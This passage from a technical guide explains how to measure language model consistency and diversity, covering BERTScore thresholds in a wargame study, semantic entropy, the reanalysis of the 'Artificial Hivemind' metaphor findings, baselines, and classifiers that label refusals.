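| Synonyms | "Trump supporters" becomes "Trump backers" | 0.08 |
| Restructuring | Two sentences about Barack Obama's age change places | 0.17 |
| Changed meaning | Americans work fewer hours than before, not more | 0.37 |

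Based on these averages, Shrivastava and colleagues took a score of 0.25 or more to mean that two responses differ at least somewhat in meaning. Scores for these three edits barely correlated with text length, which supports using the same threshold for short and long answers.

All five models exceeded the threshold. GPT-4 was the most inconsistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the least inconsistent. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline to the other government, $200 million for automated defences, and permission to use non-lethal force.

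The researchers then continued the story. An American destroyer fired on the militia boats and killed several people, after which China either called for calm or moved to take control of the waters around Taiwan. Inconsistency fell in both versions. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest this is because a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable options. Another possible reason is that the model used its own earlier recommendation as a template, since these prompts all included the same one.

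Replacing the country names with colours made no significant difference for most models. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both continuations and GPT-4o mini in the calmer one.

Lower temperatures reduced inconsistency in the four OpenAI models, but even at 0.2 their inconsistency scores were higher than those for synonyms or restructuring. To measure the effect of prompt wording, the researchers set the temperature to 0 and gave each model 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. This produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at temperature 0.2, though for GPT-4 it produced less.

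At temperature 1, the default for these models, sampling caused more inconsistency than equivalent prompts in every case. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than sampling for most of the models. Prompts that changed the crisis, the country receiving the advice or the model's role caused more inconsistency than equivalent prompts did, similar to sampling at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models. These larger changes had more effect than sampling at temperature 1 only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it might be reasonable for a model to make different decisions when the prompts differ this much.

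### Later uses of the method

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence of how consistent current models are. The scoring method is less dated. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) had models write ten clinical notes from each transcript and reported the BERTScore over all 45 pairs of notes. It also reported the percentage of pairs that matched exactly, a much stricter test. If seven notes were identical and the other three were each different, only 21 of the 45 pairs would match, or 47 percent.

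*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) used the same number of replicates on 63 test questions and also extracted the answer letter from each response. Comparing the letters shows whether the model changed its answer, while BERTScore also reflects changes in the explanation. When responses contain a clear final choice, an evaluator should report answer agreement and BERTScore separately.

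Two of the wargame researchers also worked on a psychiatric dataset, described in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). Each question in the dataset has five answer options written by experts. For 183 of the questions, the researchers computed one minus BERTScore between a model's free-text answers and the experts' options. Some questions, such as how urgently a patient needs care, have several defensible answers, so a single reference would penalise a response for choosing another acceptable option. The BERTScore software can accept several references and use the closest one, which reduces this problem if all the references are acceptable answers.

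### Does a high score mean a different decision?

The wargame study set its threshold using edited texts, which keep much of the original wording even when their meaning changes. Two independently written answers can use different words throughout and still recommend the same action, so the threshold also needs to be checked against the scores of new pairs that make the same recommendation.

The study's own examples suggest that they would often exceed 0.25:

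| Inconsistency | Model | What the two answers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both express regret for the deaths, propose talks and keep forces in place |
| 0.39 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Both seek direct contact to calm the crisis and protect naval personnel, and one also requests a ceasefire |
| 0.53 | GPT-4o mini | Both increase the naval presence, but one proposes talks and the other live-fire exercises near the opposing ships |
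| 0.73 | GPT-4 | Both turn to the UN and strengthen the fleet's defences, but the details differ |
| 0.83 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | One keeps up the military pressure and the other backs down |

The two responses in the pair at 0.39 give much the same advice, yet their score is higher than the 0.37 average for edits that changed the meaning. The pair at 0.53 arguably contains a more serious disagreement than the pair at 0.73, since live-fire exercises could start a war. The pairs at 0.53 and 0.83 came from the prompts with different crises and roles. Five chosen examples can't establish how often such cases occur, but they show that a score above 0.25 is weak evidence of a different decision.

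Suppose pairs recommending the same action have an average inconsistency score of 0.45, pairs recommending different actions average 0.60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.25 would then label about 98 percent of the same-action pairs as inconsistent. Even the best single threshold, 0.525, would classify only 77 percent of pairs correctly if the two kinds were equally common.

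Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. A model whose wording varies little might average 0.35 for same-action pairs and 0.55 for different-action pairs. If half of its pairs disagree, its overall score is 0.45. A second model with more varied wording might average 0.50 for same-action pairs. If it recommends the same action every time, it scores 0.50 and looks less consistent than the first model.

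GPT-4 may be a real example of this. Shrivastava and colleagues also asked the models to rank 19 fixed options, from a high-level visit to Taiwan to a full nuclear attack. GPT-4 had the highest inconsistency in free text but one of the lowest when ranking, so its preferences may have been steadier than its free-text answers suggested. But ranking is a different task. Any model that always puts the nuclear options last will look fairly consistent, and the prompt listed the options roughly from least to most aggressive, so a model could partly copy that order. Reversing the list changed GPT-4o mini's inconsistency.

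Response vectors need the same test. The Hugging Face tutorial gives two independently written answers to someone whose dog has eaten chocolate. Both tell the owner to work out how much the dog ate, watch for symptoms and call a vet, and the cosine similarity of their vectors is 0.958. Independently written answers that agree can therefore score very high. But an answer that listed the same symptoms and told the owner to wait until morning might also score high, and the tutorial has no such answer for comparison.

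An evaluator can replace the edited texts with labelled pairs of real replicates. Two people read perhaps 200 pairs per model, without seeing the scores, and record whether both responses in each pair recommend the same action. If the scores of agreeing and disagreeing pairs barely overlap, a threshold between them is reasonable, and the evaluator can check it on further pairs. If the scores overlap heavily, their average can still describe how much the text varies, but the evaluator shouldn't report it as a rate of changed decisions. The minimal-pair test from the previous section is a useful first check because it needs fewer labels.

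A judge can compare responses more directly. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) instructs a judge to compare only the final outcomes of two responses and to ignore hedging and differences in explanation. For a mathematical question, the responses are inconsistent if their final results differ. Open-ended advice is harder to score because the evaluator has to define what counts as the outcome. In the wargame, withdrawing one destroyer could count as a separate decision or as a detail of a policy of restraint.

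### Do the scores match human ratings?

Wu and colleagues tested whether automatic scores match people's overall sense of similarity by recruiting 2,976 participants to rate pairs of responses. Three small models each answered about a third of 100 prompts, ten times per prompt. At least five people rated each distinct pair on a six-point scale, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest.

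Across all pairs, BERTScore had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings. Two word-overlap metrics, BLEU (0.74) and ROUGE (0.73), did slightly better, as did Universal Sentence Encoder (0.75), an older response-vector method. Half of the prompts were questions about short stories, and the other half came from real conversations with chatbots. On the real conversations, BERTScore's correlation was only 0.57 to 0.60, depending on the model.

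Repeated answers probably helped all four metrics. Only 756 of the 1,000 responses were distinct, and all four metrics correctly rate identical texts as highly similar. Mistral repeated itself least and had the lowest correlations on the story questions (0.53 to 0.66), but its answers were also longer than the other models'.

These correlations are well below the 0.944 that Aynetdinov and Akbik report for BERTScore. The two studies used different correlation measures and different data, but much of the gap probably arises because Aynetdinov and Akbik compared averages over 252 instructions, whereas Wu and colleagues tested individual pairs.

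### Entailment clustering and semantic entropy

Entailment clustering replaces the graded score with a yes-or-no decision. The first replicate starts a cluster. An entailment model then compares each later replicate with one member of each existing cluster, in both directions. If each text implies the other, the replicate joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one. Comparing it with only one member of each cluster saves time but assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Entailment models don't guarantee this, so the clusters can depend on the order of the replicates.

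Semantic entropy measures how the replicates are spread over the clusters. If p(c) is the probability of cluster c, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c).

The original version, which Wu and colleagues attribute to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), uses the probabilities that the evaluated model assigned to the responses. An evaluator who can't obtain those probabilities can use the share of replicates in each cluster instead. With 20 replicates in clusters of 12 and 8, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all 20 were in one cluster, and log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, if each had its own.

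Shrivastava and colleagues tried the same clusters with a simpler score, the share of pairs of responses that fall in different clusters. For clusters of 12 and 8 responses, this is 12 × 8 = 96 of the 190 pairs, or 0.51. On the wargame answers, the score was so high for every model that it couldn't distinguish between models or experiments.

They then loosened the rule to require entailment in only one direction and no contradiction in either. This barely helped, because the entailment model classified most pairs as neutral, meaning neither answer entailed or contradicted the other. For example, one answer might recommend talks and a hotline, and another talks and a naval patrol. Neither implies the other, and a government could follow both, so the rule puts them in separate clusters even though both recommend talks.

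The problem grows with the length of the answer. If each response contains five independent details, and two responses match on each detail 80 percent of the time, they match on all five only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). With ten details, they match on all of them 11 percent of the time. Semantic entropy suits questions with short answers, such as naming a capital city, because two responses have little else to differ on.

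The high scores may have been right, since the researchers think the models rarely wrote two equivalent answers. But the test was too strict for their purpose. An evaluator could instead reduce each response to its main recommendation and cluster the recommendations, or check each response against fixed statements such as "The destroyer should withdraw." Both approaches require deciding which details matter, and in the first, a mistake in extracting a recommendation would affect every later step.

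The evaluator can avoid the neutral pairs by using embeddings, putting responses in the same cluster when their cosine exceeds a threshold and computing the entropy as before. This tends to cause the opposite error from entailment, which separates responses that agree on the main point but differ in detail. A cosine threshold may combine responses that share details but reach opposite conclusions. The entropy also depends on the threshold. If the cosines between 20 responses all lie between 0.81 and 0.85, a threshold of 0.8 produces one cluster with an entropy of 0, and a threshold of 0.86 produces 20 clusters with an entropy of 4.32 bits.

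Averaging the pairwise scores avoids that jump. The 2025 studies of clinical notes and test questions both did this with BERTScore, and Qiao and colleagues (2026) averaged distances between response vectors to compare models. Averaging requires no clusters, but it can't show whether a model's responses express two firm positions or many slightly different ones.

Wu and colleagues compared existing measures, including semantic entropy, and concluded that they generally don't match people's perception of consistency very well. Their alternative combines several measures of how confident the evaluated model was in each token. It only matched the best existing method, and it requires access to the model's internal scores, which providers of closed models often withhold. They recommend using human ratings more widely. For long recommendations, labelling a sample of pairs is still the most direct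 way to find out whether any of these scores reflects a change of decision.

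## Measuring diversity and choosing a baseline

The average pairwise score, used earlier to measure consistency, can also measure how diverse a set of responses is. When the score is cosine similarity, the average is called the mean pairwise cosine, and a lower value means a more diverse set.

If every vector has length 1, the evaluator can compute this mean without comparing the pairs. Let m be the average of the N vectors. The mean pairwise cosine is then

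(N‖m‖² − 1)/(N − 1).

For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) after normalization. Their average is (0.7, 0.7), whose squared length is 0.98. The formula then gives (2 × 0.98 − 1)/1 = 0.96, which is the cosine computed in the first section.

Sets of answers with different numbers of ideas can have the same mean pairwise cosine. Suppose five of six answers compare time to a river and one compares it to a thief. If two answers with the same metaphor have a cosine of 0.9 and two with different metaphors have 0.6, the mean is (10 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.6)/15 = 0.8. Six loose rewordings of the river metaphor, with a cosine of 0.8 for every pair, have the same mean but contain only one idea.

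Some evaluators instead report the share of pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, but which set looks more repetitive then depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the share is 67 percent for the first set and 0 for the second. At 0.75, it is 67 percent for the first and 100 percent for the second.

### The effective number of categories

If someone has sorted the responses into categories, the evaluator can measure diversity without vectors. The effective number of categories is

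exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

where p_i is the share of responses in category i. For k equally common categories it equals k. If eight of ten answers use a river, one a thief and one a weaver, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9.

Five river answers and five weaver answers would give exactly 2. The two results are nearly equal, although one set has a single dominant idea and the other has two equally common ones, so an evaluator should report the largest share along with the effective number. The effective number also depends on how finely the categories divide the responses. Counting "tide" as a kind of river, for instance, would lower it.

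### Two-dimensional plots

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. It first subtracts the average vector from every response vector. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, and each later component is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to all earlier components. A two-dimensional plot shows each response's position along the first two components.

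If the variances along the principal components are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, a plot of the first two components shows (λ₁ + λ₂)/Σλ of the total variance. With variances of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, it shows half. Two groups of responses that differ only along the third component would lie on top of each other in the plot.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used such measures to argue that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. They collected about 26,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots and selected 100 as test prompts. More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1.0, and the main results cover 25 of these models. They embedded the responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

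In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had a mean pairwise cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also close, with an average similarity of up to 0.82 between two models. With min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 81 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2 percent were above 0.8.

A prompt with only a few good answers would produce similar responses, so the researchers asked annotators how many reasonable answers each of 100 prompts allowed. The average similarity was 0.800 for prompts where at least one of three annotators said more than 20, and 0.837 for the rest. Prompts with more room for variety therefore produced only slightly more varied responses, at least as measured with the encoder.

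The study's best-known result is a PCA plot of 1,250 answers to "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", a large one for time as a river and a smaller one for time as a weaver. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* repeated this claim.

### One dominant metaphor

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the claim. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about each of 12 topics, 50 times per topic, and embedded the 9,000 answers with the same encoder. They also analysed 2,150 answers to the original time prompt, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. These answers came from 43 openly available models and were not the answers used in the plot.

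In the new data, the first two principal components explained 25 to 41 percent of the variance, depending on the topic and encoder, and 60 to 110 components were needed to explain 90 percent. If the answers had formed two tight groups, the first component alone would have explained most of the variance. But a low share in the first components is weak evidence that the answers contain many ideas, because the vectors of ordinary sentences usually vary in many directions.

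The team then clustered the vectors with three methods. A mixture model describes the vectors as a sum of several bell-shaped groups, using the number of groups that best balances fit against complexity. HDBSCAN finds dense regions, and spectral clustering finds weak links in a network that connects each answer to its nearest neighbours. The last column of the table uses subsets of the original data that are the same size as the new data.

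| Method | New answers, range over 12 topics | Original answers about time | Original answers, 15 models at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 22–41 clusters | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral clustering | 4–23 | 4 | 1–3 |

These counts depend as much on the clustering method as on the answers. With HDBSCAN, raising the minimum cluster size from 5 to 50 lowered the median count in the new data from 32.5 to 4. Mixture models can split one group into several when the vectors have many dimensions. The counts of 2 or 3 in the last column are close to the original claim, so clustering alone doesn't refute it.

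The labels are better evidence because they don't depend on an encoder. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, read the answers and listed everything each one compared time to. Of the 750 new answers about time, 604 (80.5 percent) compared it to a river. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor (18.4 percent), a pickpocket (16.4 percent) and a weaver (13.6 percent). There were also many rarer ones, such as a glacier or a candle. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers used more than one metaphor.

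Five of the 15 models often replied with a list of metaphors for the user to choose from. Most of the tail came from these lists, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in them.

| Answers | River | Weaving | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, all 750 | 80.5% | 13.6% | 6.23 |
| New, the 617 with one metaphor | 85.1% | 3.9% | 1.86 |
| Original, all 2,150 | 90.2% | 3.3% | 7.11 |

Every metaphor in a list counts towards the effective number, so a few long lists can raise it sharply. Excluding one model that brainstormed at length lowers the effective number for the original answers from 7.11 to 2.05. An evaluator has to decide whether a list of six metaphors counts as six ideas or as one answer.

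The labels don't fit the description of two clusters, but they do support the broader claim that the answers are concentrated. Among answers with a single metaphor, the effective number is lower than two equal clusters would give. The labels for whether an answer contains the river metaphor are probably accurate, since a second reader agreed with them on all 100 new answers and 98 of 100 original ones. However, that reader was also a language model, so the check measures consistency between models rather than agreement with people.

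Time was also an unusually favourable example. The labeller assigned one main idea to each of 100 answers per topic. The most common idea accounted for 68 percent of answers about time but only 23 percent of those about nature.

### Spread, directions and ideas

Diversity measures can rank the same topics very differently. Schaeffer and colleagues also computed effective rank, which estimates how many directions the vectors vary in by applying the effective-number formula to the shares of variance along the principal components. Of the 12 topics, time had the highest mean pairwise cosine between answers from the same model (0.854), making it the least diverse by that measure, but it had the second-highest effective rank. The answers stayed close to the river metaphor but varied slightly in many directions.

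A higher score may not mean more ideas either. One version of the prompt told the model that it was a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery". Averaged over the topics, the effective rank of all models' answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. Among the answers that the labeller could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to 34 percent. But the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled from 20 percent, and those may contain either new ideas or one-off variations on old ones.

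Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p test that developers need to change how they train models. The poet prompt weakens that conclusion, because a simple change in wording raised the measured diversity. The reanalysis did not test whether the resulting metaphors were good.

When responses from several models are pooled, the diversity score can be high because each model varies its answers or because each model repeats a different one. Rao's quadratic entropy, which is 1 − ‖m‖² for vectors of length 1, can separate the two. If every model contributes the same number of responses, the pooled value is the sum of a part within models and a part between them. For the new metaphors, the pooled value averaged 0.341, of which 0.191 (56 percent) was within models and 0.150 was between them.

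### A stricter baseline

A mean cosine of 0.8 is informative only when compared with the value the evaluator would expect without the claimed effect. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of answers to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement and found a median cosine of about 0.11 for these unrelated answers. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two answers to the same prompt would probably be more alike than these, whoever wrote them.

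Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used the original paper's data to look at pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. For 50 prompts, they paired answers from different clusters of vectors. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 assigned each of 100 answers to one main idea, and they paired answers with different ideas.

| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
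|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues, min-p) | Not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

A cosine above 0.8 looks extraordinary against the first baseline, but under the other two it is common even when the ideas differ. The original same-prompt pairs still pass 0.8 about twice as often as pairs from different clusters and three times as often as pairs with different labels, so an effect remains. These ratios are approximate because the figures cover different sets of prompts.

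The cluster baseline is partly circular, because the same vectors determine both the clusters and the cosines. The label baseline avoids this problem, and the two medians are close. Both baselines still use only answers from language models, so they include any style that the models share. For pairs from different prompts, the median was almost the same whether the answers came from the same model (0.111) or different models (0.109), but style might matter more when the topic is the same.

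Passing this baseline doesn't show that the models are unusually repetitive. Any realistic set of answers, including one written by people, would contain some pairs with the same idea, and those pairs would raise the share above 0.8.

Cosine similarity is also only a moderate guide to whether two answers share an idea. For the typical prompt, there was about a 73 percent chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same idea had a higher cosine than a pair with different ideas. The baseline ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 labelled prompts, so no single threshold suits them all.

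Another result in the original study has no baseline. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues selected the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers and found that they came from about eight different models on average. The number would be one if each model's answers were completely distinct from the other models' answers, and about 22 of the 25 if the answers were so alike that the selection amounted to a random draw. Nobody has measured what number to expect from 25 writers with an ordinary degree of diversity.

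Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. The second version of their paper, dated October 6, 2026, still describes the river and weaver metaphors as a clear pattern. They acknowledge that this may oversimplify creative expression and that embeddings may miss some of the variation.

### The human comparison

The original study warns that language models could narrow human creativity. Human answers to the same prompts are therefore the most relevant baseline, but the study did not collect any. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also choose that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

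*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) makes a first comparison of model and human answers, on a different set of prompts. Repeated answers from one model had a mean cosine similarity of 0.857, while answers from different people had 0.657. This comparison makes people look more diverse, because one person who answered the same question many times would also repeat themselves. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and answers from most pairs of models were still more alike than human answers were on average. However, each prompt had only about three human authors, and in Basque the human answers were more alike than the models' answers.

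*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by 10 models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, according to both human raters and three automatic methods. This supports the claim of homogeneity without relying on a cosine threshold. But people who write for a fiction forum may try harder to be original than most people, so the gap could be smaller for everyday requests.

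The answer may also depend on which kind of similarity the evaluator measures. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Hu, Underwood and colleagues, 2026) argues that models share meaning but differ in form, and that embedding similarity hides this difference.

### How to choose a baseline

The evaluator should write the claim as a comparison, then find responses that lack the claimed property but are otherwise as similar as possible. At a minimum, the prompt, format and length should match.

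| Claim | Baseline | Property that differs |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps repeating one idea | Answers to the same prompt with different ideas | Idea |
| The model's answers are less varied than people's | One answer each from many people | Author |
| A system prompt reduces variety | The same model's answers without that system prompt | System prompt |
| The model changes its recommendation between runs | Replicates that make the same recommendation | Recommendation |

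The random sentence pairs behind BERTScore's rescaling are unsuitable for any of these claims.

Longer answers tend to have higher cosine similarities, so the evaluator should give people and models the same word limit. One person can't supply 50 independent answers, so a fair comparison uses one answer from each person and one from each model.

A comparison that holds a property fixed across both sets of texts can't show whether diversity in that property changed. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) compared human texts with versions rewritten by language models to test whether the models make people's writing style more uniform. The core content stayed the same, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. Requiring the same style in both sets would have hidden this result, and a score that mainly reflects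 content might have missed it.

The evaluator should compute the baseline separately for each prompt. Suppose a model's answers to three prompts have the following mean cosines:

| Prompt | Model's answers | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

A fixed threshold of 0.7 would flag prompts A and C, although B has the largest difference. The average difference is 0.053. To estimate its uncertainty, the evaluator should resample whole prompts, not pairs, because pairs from the same prompt are not independent.

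If the study needs a threshold, it should come from the baseline. For the first claim in the table of claims, two people could label 100 answers to each prompt by idea, without seeing the cosines. The evaluator then sets each prompt's threshold at the cosine that only 5 percent of the pairs with different labels exceed. If 30 percent of all the model's pairs exceed it, the answers are closer together than answers with different ideas usually are. Testing whether they are also closer together than people's answers would require a human sample.

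## Labelling behaviours with a classifier or a judge

When a behaviour is recoverable from response vectors but hardly affects their cosine, an evaluator can train a classifier to find it. People label some of the responses, and the classifier learns which combination of the numbers in a vector goes with each label. The usual first choice is logistic regression, which for a yes-or-no behaviour gives the probability

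P(behaviour | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))).

Here x is the response vector, w contains one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. Increasing a number in x raises the probability if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. A number with a weight near zero has little effect. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of −log P over the labelled responses, where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

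In the toy example about the council's scheme, the response in favour had the vector (3, 0, 1), and the two against had (3, 0, −1) and (0, 3, −1). Suppose a classifier trained to detect opposition has w = (0, 0, −4) and b = 0. Then w · x is −4, 4 and 4, and the probabilities of opposition are 0.02, 0.98 and 0.98. The two responses about cost had a cosine of 0.8, but they get opposite labels because the weights for cost and noise are zero.

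With real embedding vectors, the classifier has many more weights to fit. With 4,096 weights and 500 labelled responses, logistic regression can usually fit every label perfectly, even if the labels are random. Software normally penalises large weights to limit this overfitting, but only accuracy on responses not used to fit the classifier is evidence that it can recognise the behaviour.

### Sixteen reasons for refusing

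von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, used this method to label why a model refused. Their 16 categories fall under two headings. A model should not comply if, for example, the request is illegal or invades someone's privacy, and it cannot comply if it lacks a skill or some necessary information.

To find refusals, the researchers averaged the vectors of known refusals, searched public training datasets for responses with high cosine similarity to that average, and had a language model check the candidates. GPT-4o then proposed a category for each of 8,650 refusals, and one of eight annotators confirmed or corrected it. Four annotators also labelled 501 of these refusals independently, without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions.

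Some categories were rare in the real data, so the team had a language model write 8,000 examples for each of 13 categories. They trained the classifier on such synthetic data, using vectors from the encoder NV-Embed-V2. With several categories, each has its own weights w_i and constant b_i, and the formula becomes

P(category i | x) = exp(w_i · x + b_i) / Σ_j exp(w_j · x + b_j).

On the refusals with four human labels, the classifier chose the majority category 52.5 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing, and agreed with at least one annotator 78.1 percent of the time. A BERT model trained for the same task scored 37.0 and 51.6 percent on these two measures. Among the language models prompted with category descriptions, Mistral Large matched the majority 52.1 percent of the time, GPT-4o 51.1 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 27.0 percent. The classifier's lead over Mistral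 Large is about two refusals, so the two are effectively tied.

A score near 52 percent partly reflects disagreement among the annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 between pairs of annotators. All four chose the same single category for 27 percent of the refusals, and between them they used four or more categories for 10 percent. The team deliberately picked unusual refusals, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher.

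Accuracy also varied by category. The classifier identified refusals due to missing context much better than BERT, though it confused them with refusals due to limits in the training data. It did worse than BERT on information hazards, which it often labelled as illegal or adult content. The annotators also often assigned information hazards together with other categories.

Some of these errors are unavoidable if the classifier receives only the response. In the paper's examples, "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the reply to requests in four different categories, so such a classifier must give all these replies the same label. An evaluator who wants the reason for a refusal should also supply the prompt.

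### Refusal or compliance

Simple keyword rules can miss many refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models and found 94 refusals. Searching for 31 phrases such as "I cannot" found only 53 of them and wrongly flagged four other responses, giving a refusal rate of 28.5 percent instead of 47 percent. A language model trained to detect refusals matched the human labels 90.0 percent of the time, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other (90.5 percent).

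*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap. WildGuard, a trained classifier, matched the human labels on 96.3 percent of responses, while phrase matching did so on 90.0 percent. These figures cover only responses on which the human annotators agreed, which are presumably easier to label.

Refusal rates from different studies may not be comparable, because the studies define refusal differently. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Reuter and Schulze, 2023) labelled 1,706 ChatGPT responses and counted an answer that opened with a disclaimer as a refusal. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) classed such answers separately, as partial refusals. The judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) follows written rules for borderline cases. For example, a reply on the harmful topic that leaves out the usable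 details counts as a refusal, and a request for clarification counts as ambiguous. Researchers should write such rules before labelling starts, since a classifier can only reproduce the definition of refusal used in its training labels.

A classifier or judge can have a high average score and still be inaccurate on the difficult classes. Khorramrouz and Levy used keywords to label about 72 percent of responses as full refusals and had language models label the rest. Compared with human labels, the combined method had an average F1 of about 92 percent, with each class weighted by its size. Obvious refusals account for most of such an average, so an evaluator should report precision and recall for each class.

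*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) uses a newer judge, GPT-5.5, to label the reasons for refusals in 3,200 responses. The judge showed moderate to high agreement with people on 100 test examples. If a reason occurs in only 5 percent of those examples, the judge's accuracy on that reason is estimated from just five cases.

### Learning the topic or the author

A classifier learns whatever best predicts the labels, which may not be the behaviour. If every refusal in the training data concerns weapons and every compliant answer concerns cooking, the classifier can separate them by detecting mentions of weapons. *Style or Content?* (2026) points out that an ordinary test set may not reveal this problem, because content and label are associated in the same way in the test data.

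A word-based classifier can rely on shortcuts, such as a model's stock phrases, but they are easy to see in its weights. Reuter and Schulze trained a logistic regression on the words and short phrases in ChatGPT's responses, and it distinguished refusal from compliance with 90.6 percent accuracy. "Cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" had large weights towards refusal, and "the" had a large weight towards compliance. ChatGPT often called itself an AI language model in 2023, so that weight might be useless for a model that doesn't use the phrase. A classifier trained on response vectors can learn the same shortcut, but reading its weights wouldn't reveal it.

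A classifier trained to detect refusals can also rely on the style of the model that wrote most of the refusals in its training data. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a classifier identified an output's model family 80.4 percent of the time and the exact model 49.6 percent of the time.

### Splitting the data by prompt and by model

The split between training and test data determines which shortcuts the test can reveal. Suppose each prompt has 20 replicates and a random 80 percent of all responses go into training. Each test response then has about 15 replicates from the same prompt in the training data, so the classifier can score well by remembering which prompts led to refusals. Splitting by prompt prevents this by keeping all of a prompt's replicates in the same set. Splitting by model tests the classifier on each model in turn after training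 it on the others.

With invented accuracy figures, the results might look like this:

| Split | Shared between training and test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Prompts and models | 96% |
| By prompt | Models | 90% |
| By model | Prompts | 78% |
| By prompt and model | Neither | 73% |

The fall from 96 to 78 percent suggests that the classifier relies heavily on the style of particular models. Someone scoring a new model on new prompts should expect something closer to 73 percent. To get that figure with five models and five groups of prompts, the evaluator tests on one model's answers to one group and trains on the other four models' answers to the other four groups.

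Accuracy can also fall from one model to another because the proportion of refusals differs, even if the classifier detects refusals equally well in both. A classifier that catches 90 percent of refusals and correctly passes 95 percent of other responses is 94.5 percent accurate when a tenth of the responses are refusals, but 92.5 percent accurate when half are. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, controls for this by repeating the comparison with matched class proportions.

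A classifier can still rely on a shortcut such as topic when the training and test sets contain different prompts. If weapons prompts lead to refusals and cooking prompts lead to recipes in both sets, topic still predicts the label. Holding out whole topics from training is a harder test. An even better test uses prompts that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, because the topic and model are then the same for both labels. Larsen's study of harmful prompts suggests that such cases are fairly common.

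The evaluator can also train a classifier on the prompts alone, to see how well the topic predicts the label. Reuter and Schulze did this for refusals and got 75.9 percent accuracy on questions from Quora. ChatGPT complied with roughly 69 percent of those questions, so always guessing compliance would have been almost as accurate, and a classifier could not have gained much from a shortcut based on the prompt.

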